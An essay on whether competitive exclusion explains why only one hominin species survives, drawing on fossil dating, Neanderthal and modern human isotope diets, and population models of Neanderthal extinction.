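The anthropologist Milford Wolpoff, who believes he coined the name "single species hypothesis" in 1968, traces the idea to Franz Weidenreich in the 1940s and credits Mayr with first applying Gause's principle to it. In a 1971 paper, Wolpoff extended the argument to the earliest hominins. He argued that culture had widened the hominin niche so far that two culture-bearing species would compete for everything, and only one would survive. Mayr had described one species filling many niches, whereas Wolpoff treated culture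 itself as the niche. The argument about AI treats intelligence the same way.

Richard Leakey and Alan Walker soon contradicted him with fossil evidence. Their 1976 paper, *Australopithecus, Homo erectus and the single species hypothesis*, reported an "unequivocal" *Homo erectus* from Koobi Fora, east of Lake Turkana in Kenya. A robust australopithecine, a hominin with a much smaller brain and enormous cheek teeth, had lived there at the same time. The paper cited Gause's book, under the name "Gauss".

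Fossils from one formation can be many generations apart, so they don't prove that the two species ever met. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) lists published dates of 2.3 to 1.3 million years ago for the robust species *Paranthropus boisei*, and 1.81 million years ago for the earliest *Homo erectus*. But the two species existed at the same time for about half a million years, or 25,000 generations of twenty years each. If one had gained on the other by 0.1% per generation, the ratio of its numbers to the other's would have grown about seventy-billion-fold. Slow exclusion can hardly explain such a long overlap. Either different things limited the two species' numbers or they lived mostly apart.

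This refutes the claim that all hominins shared a niche that only one species could occupy. It is much weaker evidence about whether two large-brained species that both depended on tools could coexist, because the australopithecines probably lived quite differently from *Homo*. Tooby and DeVore took the australopithecines' teeth and small brains as evidence of ways of life "that are not human and not yet understood". One can still argue that two species as alike as *Homo erectus* and a close relative could not have lasted together.

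In *Is There a Phylogeny of Homo?*, Wolpoff defends something like this. He moves the early, small-brained habilines out of the genus and argues that what remains is a single lineage, *Homo sapiens*, throughout the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. He cites anatomical features that persisted in particular regions and gene exchange between populations. But his conclusion may rest on classification rather than evidence, because if every large-brained population counts as *Homo sapiens*, no fossil can reveal two large-brained species living side by side. A more informative question is whether two such populations, whatever their names, lived in the same region and ate the same food.

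### Winterhalder's objection

The Koobi Fora fossils showed that the hypothesis was false, but not where its reasoning had gone wrong. In *Hominid paleoecology* (1980), Bruce Winterhalder noted that even some opponents of the hypothesis seemed to accept that competitive exclusion implied a single species, and argued against it only from how fossils were classified. He thought the inference was unsound because the exclusion principle depends on too many assumptions to settle whether two hominins coexisted. Ecologists had developed the principle largely to explain why communities contain so many species. He observed that nearly every change that makes it more realistic also reveals another way for competitors to coexist.

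Winterhalder (1981), in *Hominid paleoecology and competitive exclusion*, worked out how a hominin would probably respond to a competitor. At first it would move to slightly different places, because patches the competitor had emptied wouldn't be worth the walk, and it might also feed at different times. It wouldn't need to change its diet straight away, because a root that was worth digging up before would still be worth digging up when found. Over evolutionary time, its diet would probably diverge as well.

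Van Holstein and Foley cite research suggesting that competition between *Homo* and *Paranthropus* in East Africa caused their lower premolars to diverge. Winterhalder found that, in theory, coexisting species can overlap more ecologically than anthropologists tended to allow when comparing the measurements of two fossil species. Some pairs of fossils that look too similar to be separate species might therefore have belonged to species that could coexist.

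His sharpest criticism was that equating niche with culture "has no analytic meaning". To judge how much two species overlap, an ecologist needs something to measure, such as the size of their prey or the hours when they feed, and culture provides no such scale. Vultures and hummingbirds both fly, but flight is not a niche that only one of them can hold, because vultures eat carrion and hummingbirds drink nectar. The same objection applies to treating general intelligence as a niche.

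Wolpoff's supporters could reasonably reply that although vultures can't drink nectar, a species with culture might learn to eat nearly anything, so two such species could overlap on every scale an ecologist might measure. Researchers could test that claim about the range of foods each species eats.

Winterhalder added that a generalist is usually the weaker competitor, though hominins seem to have been successful generalists. The tuber example suggests one way a generalist could succeed, since a second food can make up for being worse at getting the first. He also warned that extinction was "not unlikely" even for a long-lived hominin lineage that competed well, so the survival of only one species today doesn't prove that it eliminated the rest.

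### Counting species through time

If hominins had all competed for a limited set of niches, then as more species filled those niches, new species should have appeared less often and extinctions should have become more common. Biologists have found the first pattern in many, but not all, groups of vertebrates. Van Holstein and Foley looked for both patterns in hominins.

They merged three fossil databases and added recent finds, for a total of 385 records of hominin species at particular places and dates. (Every relationship had the same direction when they repeated the analysis with 267 records, counting each complex of sites only once.) The oldest known fossil of a species is very unlikely to be its first member, so they estimated when each of 17 species began and ended, allowing the chance of fossilisation to vary. Their estimates put the beginnings 370,000 to 490,000 years earlier on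 average than the published dates, and the ends 150,000 to 270,000 years later.

They then fitted a model in which rates of speciation and extinction could rise or fall with the number of species. A positive value means the rate rose with diversity, and a negative value means it fell. The method is Bayesian, so under the model's assumptions there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies inside the 95 percent credible interval.

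For hominins as a whole, speciation probably fell as diversity rose, as in many other vertebrates. The probability was between 73 and 82 percent, depending on how they estimated the dates. Extinction showed no clear relationship. The results for *Homo* were different:

| Dates used for *Homo* | Speciation and diversity (95% interval) | Extinction and diversity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Published dates | 0.27 (−0.80 to 1.58) | −0.56 (−2.41 to 0.53) |
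| Fossilisation varies over time | 1.47 (−1.85 to 5.41) | −4.68 (−7.76 to −0.95) |
| Fossilisation varies over a species' lifespan | 2.06 (−1.80 to 6.24) | −7.90 (−10.82 to −4.61) |

On these estimates, *Homo* produced more new species and lost fewer when more hominin species were around, the reverse of simple exclusion. The speciation result is uncertain, since all three intervals include zero and the probability of a positive relationship ranges from 68 to 84 percent. A separate analysis based on a hominin family tree gives it more support. When Van Holstein and Foley tested that method on simulated trees with no real relationship, it wrongly found one in 31 percent of them, but this was almost always negative, unlike the positive relationship they found in *Homo*.

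The extinction result looks much stronger, at least in the two models that allow for missing fossils. But those models include only six extinct species of *Homo*, and four of the six disappeared within the last 100,000 years, according to the dates used in the models. So the result depends heavily on one episode, which may have had a single cause. Van Holstein and Foley didn't compare diversity with climate in their model. They accept that climate could have produced the pattern, though they doubt that any one climatic event explains it.

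They still think competition mattered. Crowding in one region could have driven some populations into new habitats, where they adapted and became new species while the old ones survived at home. New species would then appear more often when diversity was high, even though competition had started the process. Existing species might also have created opportunities for others by burning vegetation or changing the numbers of large prey. To explain the extinctions, Van Holstein and Foley suggest that a species with some innovation occasionally replaced several others at about the same time. *Homo erectus* may have done this to earlier forms of *Homo*, and *Homo sapiens* to the hominins of the late Pleistocene. The last extinctions would then have come when few species were left.

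This interpretation is plausible, but the study's data are a count of species and don't include what any of them ate, so they can't show whether two species relied on the same limiting resource. The count is evidence against a single hominin niche that one species filled and the others couldn't enter.

Žliobaitė (2024) found in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* that hominin species became more likely to die out as they aged, and that widespread species were more likely to spread further. In most mammal groups, a species' chance of dying out doesn't depend on its age, and its chance of spreading further doesn't depend on how widely it has already spread. She suggests that hominins may have competed under different rules, which might help explain why only one species remains. She also warns that the data are few and that anthropologists may have named too many species. With a more cautious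 list of species, hominins look more like other mammals.

### A species of specialists

Van Holstein and Foley mention the "extreme generalism" of *Homo sapiens* as one reason why other late hominins might have stopped producing new species. In 2018, the archaeologists Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart described our species more precisely as a "generalist specialist". In their account, *Homo sapiens* spread into deserts, tropical rainforests, high mountains and the Arctic, while particular populations became specialists in each. They thought this set our species apart from earlier members of *Homo*. That contrast depends partly on an absence of evidence, since one well-dated site could show that an older species lived in a place where it now seems only our species lived.

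The Netsilik's clothes, snow houses and harpoons suited the Arctic and would have been little use in a rainforest. A competitor that emptied the Arctic of seals could have ruined the Netsilik without affecting rainforest foragers. Such differences protect people less today, because most live on food and fuel from somewhere else.

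## How far the diets of Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped

Neanderthals and modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) provide a closer test of competitive exclusion than *Homo erectus* and the australopithecines, because both had large brains and depended on tools. Neanderthals were living in Europe when modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago, and died out within several thousand years. If the two ate the same food, one might have left too little for the other. Bone chemistry and food remains give some idea of what each ate.

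### How bone records diet

The body makes collagen, the main protein in bone, from protein in food and replaces it slowly, so an adult's collagen reflects several years of meals. Collagen contains nitrogen and carbon, each of which has a common light form and a rarer heavy form. These forms are called isotopes, and the share of the heavy one depends partly on diet.

Laboratories express the nitrogen result as a difference from air, in parts per thousand (‰):

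δ¹⁵N = [(¹⁵N/¹⁴N in the sample) / (¹⁵N/¹⁴N in air) − 1] × 1,000

A value of 10‰ means the ratio of heavy to light nitrogen in the bone is 1 percent higher than in air. The carbon measure, δ¹³C, works the same way with a marine carbonate as the standard, and its values for bone are negative.

Animals excrete light nitrogen slightly more readily than heavy nitrogen, so heavy nitrogen builds up at each step of a food chain. Richards and Trinkaus (2009), in *Isotopic evidence for the diets of European Neanderthals and early modern humans*, report that it increases by 3 to 5‰ from the protein an animal eats to its collagen. They give typical European nitrogen values of 0 to 2‰ for plants, 3 to 7‰ for herbivores and 6 to 12‰ for carnivores. Food chains in water often have more steps, so seals reach 18 to 20‰.

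Carbon isotopes mainly distinguish land food from marine food. Animals that eat only land food have δ¹³C values near −20‰, and those that eat only marine food near −12‰. A person at −18‰ is a quarter of the way between the two, which suggests that about a quarter of their protein came from the sea. Freshwater fish usually resemble land food on this measure, so researchers have to use nitrogen values to detect them.

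Plants are hard to detect by either measure. Fats and carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, as *4000 years of human dietary evolution in central Germany* explains, so all the nitrogen in collagen comes from protein. If someone eats equal weights of meat that is 20 percent protein and roots that are 2 percent protein, 91 percent of the protein comes from the meat. *Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals* (Wißing, Rougier and colleagues, 2019) notes that a diet of about half plants gives a nitrogen value less than one standard deviation below a pure carnivore's. Very heavy plant eating can still show up when researchers combine several isotopes, as they did for later hunter-gatherers in *Isotopic evidence of high reliance on plant food among Later Stone Age hunter-gatherers at Taforalt, Morocco*.

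### Comparing people with local animals

A person's nitrogen value means little without values from animals that lived in the same place at about the same time. Eel Point 1, a modern human from south Wales, had a value of 11.4‰, while two bison of about the same age from nearby Paviland averaged 8.4‰. The difference of 3.0‰ is one step up the food chain, so this person probably got most of their protein from herbivores such as bison and horses.

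Oase 1, a modern human who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago, had a nitrogen isotope value (δ15N) of 13.3‰, while red deer from the same cave averaged 5.4‰. Each step up the food chain adds about 3 to 5‰, so the protein in this person's food must have averaged between 8.3 and 10.3‰, far above the deer. Richards and Trinkaus thought freshwater fish were the best explanation.

| Individual | δ¹⁵N | Animal used for comparison | Difference |
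|---|---|---|---|
| Eel Point 1, Wales | 11.4‰ | Bison, 8.4‰ | 3.0‰ |
| Paviland 1, Wales | 10.4‰ | Bison, 6.2‰ | 4.2‰ |
| Brno-Francouzská 1, Czech Republic | 12.3‰ | One herbivore bone, 5.2‰ | 7.1‰ |
| Oase 1, Romania | 13.3‰ | Red deer, 5.4‰ | 7.9‰ |
| Wolf from the Oase cave | 11.5‰ | Red deer, 5.4‰ | 6.1‰ |

The wolf's value casts some doubt on the evidence for fish. It is also more than one step above the deer's, yet Richards and Trinkaus concluded that wolves there ate mostly deer. Either the step can exceed 5‰ or the deer bones don't represent the local prey very well. The second explanation is plausible because the animal bones from the cave span about 30,000 years.

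Nitrogen values are also hard to interpret in Romania, where some extinct cave bears have values high enough to suggest that they ate meat. A more detailed analysis in *Heavy reliance on plants for Romanian cave bears* suggests that the same bears were plant eaters. Presumably some local plants had unusually high values, and a person who ate animals that fed on them could have had a high value too. Oase 1's value was still 1.8‰ above the highest wolf value, so fish remain a reasonable explanation, though not the only one.

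### Neanderthals and modern humans compared

Richards and Trinkaus compared 13 adult Neanderthals, who lived between about 120,000 and 37,000 years ago, with early modern humans from about 40,000 to 27,000 years ago. They had carbon isotope values for 14 of the modern humans and nitrogen isotope values for 10. The Neanderthals' values were consistent across Europe. Wherever researchers had local animals for comparison, the Neanderthals' nitrogen values were 3 to 5‰ above those of herbivores and close to those of wolves and hyenas. Richards and Trinkaus concluded that Neanderthals got all or most of their protein from large herbivores.

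The modern humans varied more. One from coastal Italy and another from further inland in France apparently got 20 to 30 percent of their protein from the sea. Several had higher nitrogen values than any of the Neanderthals, perhaps because they ate freshwater fish. This is the main isotopic evidence that modern humans had a broader diet.

Oase 1 was the only modern human in the comparison who lived at the same time as Neanderthals. Most of the others had no associated animal bones to serve as a baseline, often because excavators in the nineteenth or early twentieth century had not kept them. Richards and Trinkaus therefore asked for more evidence from regions where the two groups overlapped. They also warned against attributing the difference to intelligence. Modern humans may have been more numerous, which could have pushed them to use foods that were harder to get.

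Wißing and colleagues compared Neanderthals and modern humans from one site, the Troisième caverne at Goyet in Belgium. Eighteen Neanderthal specimens from the cave had nitrogen values between 10.7 and 12.5‰, averaging about 11.6‰. Two modern humans had values of 10.9 and 11.4‰, within that range. Their carbon values also matched, and neither group showed any sign of eating fish.

The researchers then used a statistical model to find mixtures of prey that could have produced these values. For both modern humans, mammoth and reindeer each supplied roughly 25 to 30 percent of the animal protein, rhinoceros 15 to 20 percent, and horses and wild cattle about 10 percent each. Mammoth and reindeer were also the Neanderthals' most important prey. The exact shares are less certain than the overall similarity, because some local horses had values like those of mammoths and the model could not fully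 distinguish the two.

When Wißing and colleagues grouped all the meat eaters and omnivores by their isotope values, the first division separated every human except one Neanderthal from the other animals. Neanderthals and modern humans resembled each other more than either resembled wolves, hyenas or lions. This suggests that modern humans were the Neanderthals' closest competitors for food.

Older modern humans in Germany also lived on large land animals. In *The ecology, subsistence and diet of ~45,000-year-old Homo sapiens at Ilsenhöhle*, Smith, Ruebens and colleagues (2024) compared 10 human samples from this cave in the town of Ranis with 52 from other mammals. The human carbon values were similar to those of the herbivores, which suggests that these people, who lived in cold steppe or tundra, ate several land species. They lived much closer in time to the late Neanderthals than the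 two modern humans from Goyet did, so they are better evidence of what modern humans ate when they arrived.

### How date, place and preservation can mislead

The two modern humans in the Goyet comparison have radiocarbon ages of about 30,900 and 29,400 years, whereas most of the dated Neanderthals from the cave have ages between 36,600 and 41,200. The prey bones in the model date mainly from the Neanderthals' time. If nitrogen values in the local plants changed between the two periods, a Neanderthal and a modern human with the same nitrogen value could have had different diets.

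*Neandertal versus Modern Human Dietary Responses to Climatic Fluctuations* cites a warning from Hervé Bocherens, a specialist in ancient isotopes, that heavy nitrogen levels may have risen throughout land food chains between 31,000 and 35,000 years ago. Calibrated radiocarbon dates place the Goyet modern humans at roughly 34,000 to 35,000 years ago. If the rise reached Belgium, these people may have eaten more plants, or less mammoth, than their nitrogen values suggest. The rise could also explain some of the high values that researchers have attributed to eating fish.

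Such shifts can be as large as the effect of a different diet. In northern Europe, herbivores' nitrogen values were about 3‰ lower around the coldest part of the last ice age than before or after it, a difference as large as one step in the food chain. Even the two sets of bison bones from Paviland in the table differ by 2.2‰.

Age at death also affects nitrogen values. Breastfeeding raises a child's value because the child is in effect feeding on its mother, so Richards and Trinkaus left out a young Neanderthal from Engis. At Spy, another Belgian cave, the highest value is 12.5‰, from a child of about eighteen months, while the other Neanderthal remains range from 10.8 to 11.4‰.

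Collagen also decays faster in warm places, and according to *Pre-agricultural intensification of plant use in Pleistocene Sri Lankan rainforests* (2026), it rarely survives in the tropics or in fossils older than 20,000 to 100,000 years. The collagen evidence therefore probably over-represents cold regions, where people had few plants to eat and large herds to hunt.

### Amino acids and zinc

Researchers can avoid the baseline problem by measuring the amino acids in collagen separately. Phenylalanine keeps nearly the same nitrogen value as it passes up a food chain, so it reflects the local plants. Glutamate gains heavy nitrogen at each step. The difference between their values indicates an animal's position in the food chain, so bones from its prey aren't needed. Researchers used this method to show that the Romanian bears were plant eaters.

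Jaouen and colleagues (2019), in *Exceptionally high δ15N values in collagen single amino acids*, measured nitrogen isotopes in single amino acids from the collagen of two Neanderthals from the French sites of Les Cottés and Grotte du Renne. Other researchers had suggested that high nitrogen values might come from eating mammoths, young animals, rotten meat, cooked food, freshwater fish, carnivores or mushrooms. Jaouen and colleagues found that mammal meat alone could account for the values.

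The same method gave a different result at Spy, where it indicated that Neanderthals ate a substantial amount of plant protein, which was barely detectable from ordinary collagen values. So diets varied among Neanderthals, and two groups with similar collagen values may have eaten quite different foods. *Reconstructing Hominin Diets with Stable Isotope Analysis of Amino Acids*, a 2022 review, called for systematic comparisons of Neanderthals and modern humans across regions, because researchers still knew little about whether the two foraged differently.

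Zinc isotopes provide a separate check on diet, and they can still be measured in tooth enamel after collagen has gone. In living animals around Koobi Fora in Kenya, *Zinc isotope ratios of bones and teeth as new dietary indicators* found that carnivores had zinc values 0.4 to 0.5‰ lower than herbivores. In *A Neandertal dietary conundrum*, Jaouen, Villalba-Mouco and colleagues (2022) found that the enamel of a Neanderthal from Gabasa in Spain had the lowest zinc value in the local food web, which fits a carnivore. But they could not tell whether such extreme values came from diet alone or partly from a peculiarity of Neanderthal metabolism. If metabolism contributed, a Neanderthal and a modern human could have eaten the same food and had different values.

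### Rotten meat and maggots

Some anthropologists doubt that any human could live on as much meat as the nitrogen values seem to imply. In *Neanderthals likely ate fermented meat with a side of maggots*, Melanie Beasley explains that people who eat as much protein as lions do, without enough of other nutrients, can suffer potentially fatal protein poisoning. Traditional Arctic hunters avoid it partly by eating fat.

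*Neanderthals, hypercarnivores, and maggots* (Beasley, Lesnik and Speth, 2025) proposed that Neanderthals regularly ate decaying meat along with the fly larvae in it. Many northern peoples stored meat until it rotted and considered it a delicacy. The researchers measured 389 larvae from human bodies donated to a forensic laboratory (Popular Archaeology, *Neanderthal remains have high nitrogen levels likely because they munched on maggots*, 2025). The decaying muscle had nitrogen values between −0.6 and 7.7‰, while the larvae ranged from 5.4 to 43.2‰. Eating a fairly small amount of larvae could therefore raise a person's nitrogen value enough to make them look like a pure carnivore, even if they also ate plenty of plants.

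Decaying meat by itself seems to have a weaker effect. In 2018 Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, described an experiment by the anthropologist Kimberly Foecke, who left twelve steaks outdoors for two weeks. The steaks' heavy nitrogen levels rose in the first week and fell in the second.

Beasley acknowledged that nobody had calculated how many maggots a Neanderthal would have needed to eat. Guil-Guerrero (2026), in *Reassessing the Larval Consumption Hypothesis in Neanderthal Diet*, attempted that calculation. If larvae and herbivores are the only sources of protein, the share from larvae is

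share = (person's value − food-chain step − herbivore value) / (larval value − herbivore value).

He set the person's value at 14‰. With herbivores at 8‰, larvae at 12‰ and a step of 5‰, the share of larvae is (14 − 5 − 8) / (12 − 8), or 25 percent. That was the most favourable case in the range he considered realistic. Most other cases required a much larger share, and some required more than 100 percent, so he concluded that larvae could only have been a minor part of the explanation.

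Guil-Guerrero's assumptions make the hypothesis look weaker than it may be. None of the Neanderthals from Goyet or Spy reached 14‰, and many of the larvae Beasley measured may have been above 12‰. If the person is instead at the Goyet average of 11.6‰, the herbivores are at 6‰ and the step from diet to consumer is 4‰, larvae at 12‰ would have to supply 27 percent of the protein, but larvae at 30‰ only 7 percent. Guil-Guerrero also considered larvae near 20‰ and still arrived at 15 to 25 percent, but he again assumed a target of 14‰.

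On the other hand, ordinary meat may be enough. If the step is 5‰ and the herbivores average 6.6‰, a person who gets all their protein from fresh meat will have a value of 11.6‰ without eating any larvae. Mammoths had higher nitrogen values than most other herbivores, so a diet rich in mammoth could easily produce a value that high.

The maggots matter less to the comparison with modern humans than one might expect. The anthropologist John Hawks points out in *Bizarre foods* that early modern humans had even higher nitrogen values than Neanderthals and could have eaten maggots too. He adds that researchers can take only a few measurements from each individual, while many combinations of food could produce the same results. Two groups with matching isotope values may therefore have eaten different foods.

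### Bones, shells and plants from the sites

Cut-marked animal bones can identify prey that isotopes can't, and they confirm that both groups regularly hunted large herbivores. Remains at Goyet and Spy suggest that people hunted young mammoths and perhaps their mothers. Bones from other sites show that Neanderthals hunted reindeer in particular seasons.

The usual argument that the diets differed concerns small game. The archaeologist Mary Stiner and her colleagues divided small animals into slow ones, such as tortoises and shellfish, and quick ones, such as hares and partridges. Slow animals are easy to collect but their numbers recover slowly, while quick animals are harder to catch but breed fast enough to withstand heavier hunting. At Mediterranean sites, Stiner's group found that people later relied more on quick animals, and took this as a sign that growing human populations had used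 up the slow ones.

Rabbits were abundant in Iberia and could have fed people after larger prey became scarce. Some archaeologists have argued that modern humans ate them and Neanderthals mostly did not. But Neanderthals caught rabbits at some sites, so the two groups differed at most in how often they caught them. A few rabbit remains at a Neanderthal site don't prove that rabbits could have supported the group through a bad winter.

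Neanderthals in southern Europe also ate aquatic foods that the collagen evidence tends to miss. They ate shellfish on the coast of southern Spain, and Hawks cites evidence of fish and marine mammals from sites in Gibraltar, Italy and France. He suspects that fish were more important than the fish bones found in caves suggest, because people who caught a fish often ate it on the spot instead of carrying it back. Richards and Trinkaus accept that Neanderthals sometimes ate aquatic foods, and say that fish eaten once a month would barely show up in collagen.

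Archaeologists have also found microscopic plant remains in the hardened plaque on Neanderthal teeth, charred plant food in their hearths, and chemical traces of plants in their faeces. This evidence shows that Neanderthals knew many edible plants, but it doesn't show how many calories they got from them. Modern humans did not necessarily eat a wider range of foods than Neanderthals everywhere. Those at Goyet seem to have eaten much the same large animals as the Neanderthals had. Drucker, Naito and colleagues (2017) found isotopic evidence that the oldest modern humans from far southeast Europe ate mammoth and plants.

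Large game was probably a major food for both groups in the colder parts of Europe. Modern humans may have eaten fish and small, fast animals more often, but this varied by place and period, and southern Neanderthals ate some of those foods too.

### From a shared diet to competition

Fabre, Condemi and colleagues (2011), in *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans*, analysed 599 isotope values and concluded that Neanderthals and modern humans had similar diets while Europe's climate was deteriorating. They took this as evidence of competition for resources. But similar diets lead to competition only if the two groups fed on the same herds at about the same time and food shortages were limiting their numbers.

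The modern humans from Goyet can't have competed with most of the Neanderthals from the same cave, who died thousands of years earlier. *Strontium isotope evidence for Neanderthal and modern human mobility* found that three Neanderthal teeth and two modern human teeth from Fumane Cave in northern Italy had similar strontium values, which reflect local rock. Both groups therefore used the land around the cave, but perhaps not at the same time. The modern humans at Ranis are more likely to have competed with Neanderthals, because Neanderthals still lived in Belgium, more than 400 kilometres to the west, at around the same time.

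Even neighbours with the same diet may hunt different herds. Wißing and colleagues measured sulphur, which also varies with the local rock, in Neanderthals from Goyet and Spy. The Spy Neanderthals had apparently fed nearby, while those from Goyet had got most of their food elsewhere. The two groups had similar nitrogen values, so from nitrogen alone we might have concluded that they hunted the same herds.

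Some modern humans and Neanderthals certainly met. Hawks notes that a person known as Oase 1 had a Neanderthal ancestor only five or six generations back, so members of the two groups were together within about 150 years of that person's life. We can't tell from this whether either group was short of food.

If cold, disease or injuries kept Neanderthals too few to reduce the herds much, newcomers could have killed plenty of reindeer without starving any Neanderthals. To show competition, researchers need evidence that prey had become scarce enough to limit the hunters. Stiner's evidence on small game is of this kind, because people seldom chase hares when tortoises are easy to find. But it comes mainly from the Mediterranean, and much of it dates from after the Neanderthals had disappeared.

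Wißing and colleagues suggest that mammoths became scarcer in northern Europe after modern humans arrived. At an older German site, horses and mammoths had distinct isotope values, as was usual on the cold grasslands of the time. Later, some horses had values typical of mammoths, possibly because they were grazing where mammoths used to. The researchers attribute the change to heavier hunting by a modern human population up to ten times as dense as the Neanderthal one. But the change was already visible at the last Neanderthal sites in Belgium, where archaeologists have found no modern human tools of the same age, so climate, or modern humans living further away, might have started it.

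The shortage may also have been of fat or carbohydrate. People can't live on lean meat without enough of one or the other, and wild animals are often lean, so Neanderthals could have had more than enough protein and still gone hungry. In that case, the two groups might have competed hardest for the fattest animals. Collagen isotopes would show little sign of this, because they reflect almost only the protein in a diet.

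A difference in diet wouldn't rule out competition either. Suppose Neanderthals got all their food from reindeer, while modern humans got a third of theirs from fish. If kills fall in proportion to the number of reindeer, modern humans could survive with a third fewer reindeer than Neanderthals needed, even if they were no better at hunting them. Like the deep tubers in the earlier example, fish would let one group keep hunting a shared food after the other could no longer live on it.

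## Whether competition explains the Neanderthals' disappearance

Neanderthals had survived several hundred thousand years of changing climate in Europe and the Near East before modern humans arrived. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020) dates the replacement to about 42,000 to 40,000 years ago in most regions, though a few groups survived in southern Iberia until perhaps 36,000 years ago. The timing suggests that modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. But the two groups' similar diets don't prove that food was scarce, so researchers have used models to test whether competition, climate, chance or interbreeding could have caused the disappearance.

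### Suitable land without Neanderthals

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, asked whether the last Neanderthals lived everywhere the climate allowed. They took radiocarbon-dated sites from three periods: a series of short mild phases (43,300 to 40,200 years ago), a severe cold phase (until 38,600) and a longer mild phase (until 36,500). They inferred from stone tools which species had lived at each site. An algorithm then used simulated temperature and rainfall to identify the conditions each species' sites had in common, and mapped all the parts of Europe that had those conditions.

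Banks and colleagues modelled where Neanderthals could have lived in the milder climate that followed a cold phase, assuming they occupied the same conditions as before. The model predicted a wider range, but the Neanderthal sites from the milder phase were all near the Mediterranean. Modern humans meanwhile spread into a greater variety of climates, including southern Iberia, which had not suited them before. Banks and colleagues concluded that the climate had not shrunk the Neanderthals' habitat, so competition from modern humans must have kept them out of most of it.

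This works only if Neanderthals still needed the same conditions as before. Banks and colleagues checked this by testing whether each model could predict where the next period's sites were. The table uses the areas where most of their ten model runs agreed, and its last column is recalculated from their counts.

| Model and the period it predicts | Share of map marked suitable | Sites inside that area | Chance of at least that many by luck |
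|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals, cold phase | 38% | 4 of 9 | 47% |
| Neanderthals, later mild phase | 57% | 4 of 5 | 28% |
| Modern humans, cold phase | 35% | 12 of 17 | 0.3% |
| Modern humans, later mild phase | 46% | 20 of 24 | 0.02% |

The models for modern humans passed the test easily. The paper reports that the Neanderthal models did too, but five sites are too few to show it. The published probabilities for the later mild phase, between 5.8 and 14 percent, are above the usual 5 percent threshold even though they are too low, since they count only results better than the one observed. Neanderthals may have kept the same habitat, but this test can't show whether they did.

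Ruling out climate would not show that competition caused the Neanderthals' disappearance. The Neanderthal specialist Clive Finlayson raised this objection to a different study, which ruled out a volcanic eruption and suggested that modern humans were the cause instead. In Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?*, he called this reasoning the "default argument" and asked for direct evidence.

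### A small group with better techniques

The basic competition equations treat each species' carrying capacity as fixed. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) makes carrying capacity depend on culture. In its model, a larger population produces more innovations, and better techniques let the same land support more people. A species living alone can therefore settle at either a small population with a simple culture or a large population with an advanced one.

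Gilpin and colleagues found that a small group of modern humans could exclude a larger local population of Neanderthals, even if the two were equally intelligent, provided the modern humans started with a higher level of culture. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, presumably because a small band has to become large enough to sustain its techniques before it forgets them.

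*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) presents a version of the competition model in which carrying capacity jumps once enough people are skilled. Suppose a region can support 300 people with the advanced techniques or 100 without them, and both competition coefficients are 0.5. If only modern humans have the techniques, Neanderthals die out, because they could recover from rarity only if the coefficient for modern humans' effect on them were below 100/300, or 0.33. If both coefficients were 0.2, about 42 Neanderthals would survive beside 292 modern humans.

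If the Neanderthals learn the techniques from their neighbours, both carrying capacities are 300, and the two species settle at 200 each even with a competition coefficient of 0.5. Wakano and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that neither species copies the other. In their model, modern humans need a cultural lead that Neanderthals don't acquire in order to replace them. Archaeologists disagree about whether modern humans had much of a lead.

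In Wakano and colleagues' spatial model, modern humans could advance in two waves. The first could spread because competition with Neanderthals was weak. It was sparse and had few skilled people, so it might leave little for archaeologists to find. A second wave could follow when a cultural difference made modern humans more numerous. The two species coexisted for long periods unless their niches overlapped almost completely. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) continues this work by examining how a bottleneck in the landscape affects such an expansion.

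### Turning causes on and off

Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving across a landscape with changing temperature, rainfall and vegetation. In the simulation, the two species competed for the same food and a small fraction interbred, according to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*. Timmermann could switch off abrupt climate change, interbreeding or competition and compare the result with fossils, artefacts and genetic data.

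According to the preprint's abstract, reproduced on the blog Dispatches from Turtle Island (2020), rapid climate swings mattered regionally, especially in northern Europe, but were not a major cause of the overall extinction. The model produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

This finding shows how large an advantage Timmermann's model needed to reproduce the record, assuming that the two species ate the same food. He chose the advantage by seeing which value fit, and nobody measured it from hunting success or prey numbers. A model that left out another cause of the disappearance would need a larger advantage to make up for it.

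Some researchers have paid more attention to the food itself. *Modeling the disappearance of the Neanderthals using principles of population dynamics and ecology* (2018) adds the shared resource to the competition equations as a separate variable, so a user can test what happens when the two species use it differently. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity* (2023) links coexistence to how many large herbivores a region could support. Including the food supply is closer to what the exclusion principle requires, although estimates of how many animals the land could feed don't measure how many the hunters left alive.

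### Replacement by luck

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being better at anything. Their simulation starts with Neanderthal bands in Europe and the Levant and modern human bands in Africa. At each step one band dies out at random, and a copy of another band, chosen at random regardless of species, takes over its territory. Occasionally a band from Africa takes the territory instead.

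If bands migrate only out of Africa, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear eventually, because more modern humans will arrive if those in Europe die out, whereas the Neanderthals' extinction would be permanent. Even if migration runs both ways at the same rate per band, modern humans are still likely to outlast the Neanderthals. If Africa held three times as many bands, the odds in their favour would be nearly nine to one.

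Kolodny and Feldman then asked whether modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals fast enough by chance alone. With 100 bands of 50 people and 12,000 years of overlap, they could reject this explanation only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years, or 24 times in all. With 5,000 years of overlap, a territory would have to change hands about every 200 years for chance alone to remain a possible explanation. Anthropologists have recorded rates in that range for traditional societies, but most of those societies farmed and lived in much larger groups.

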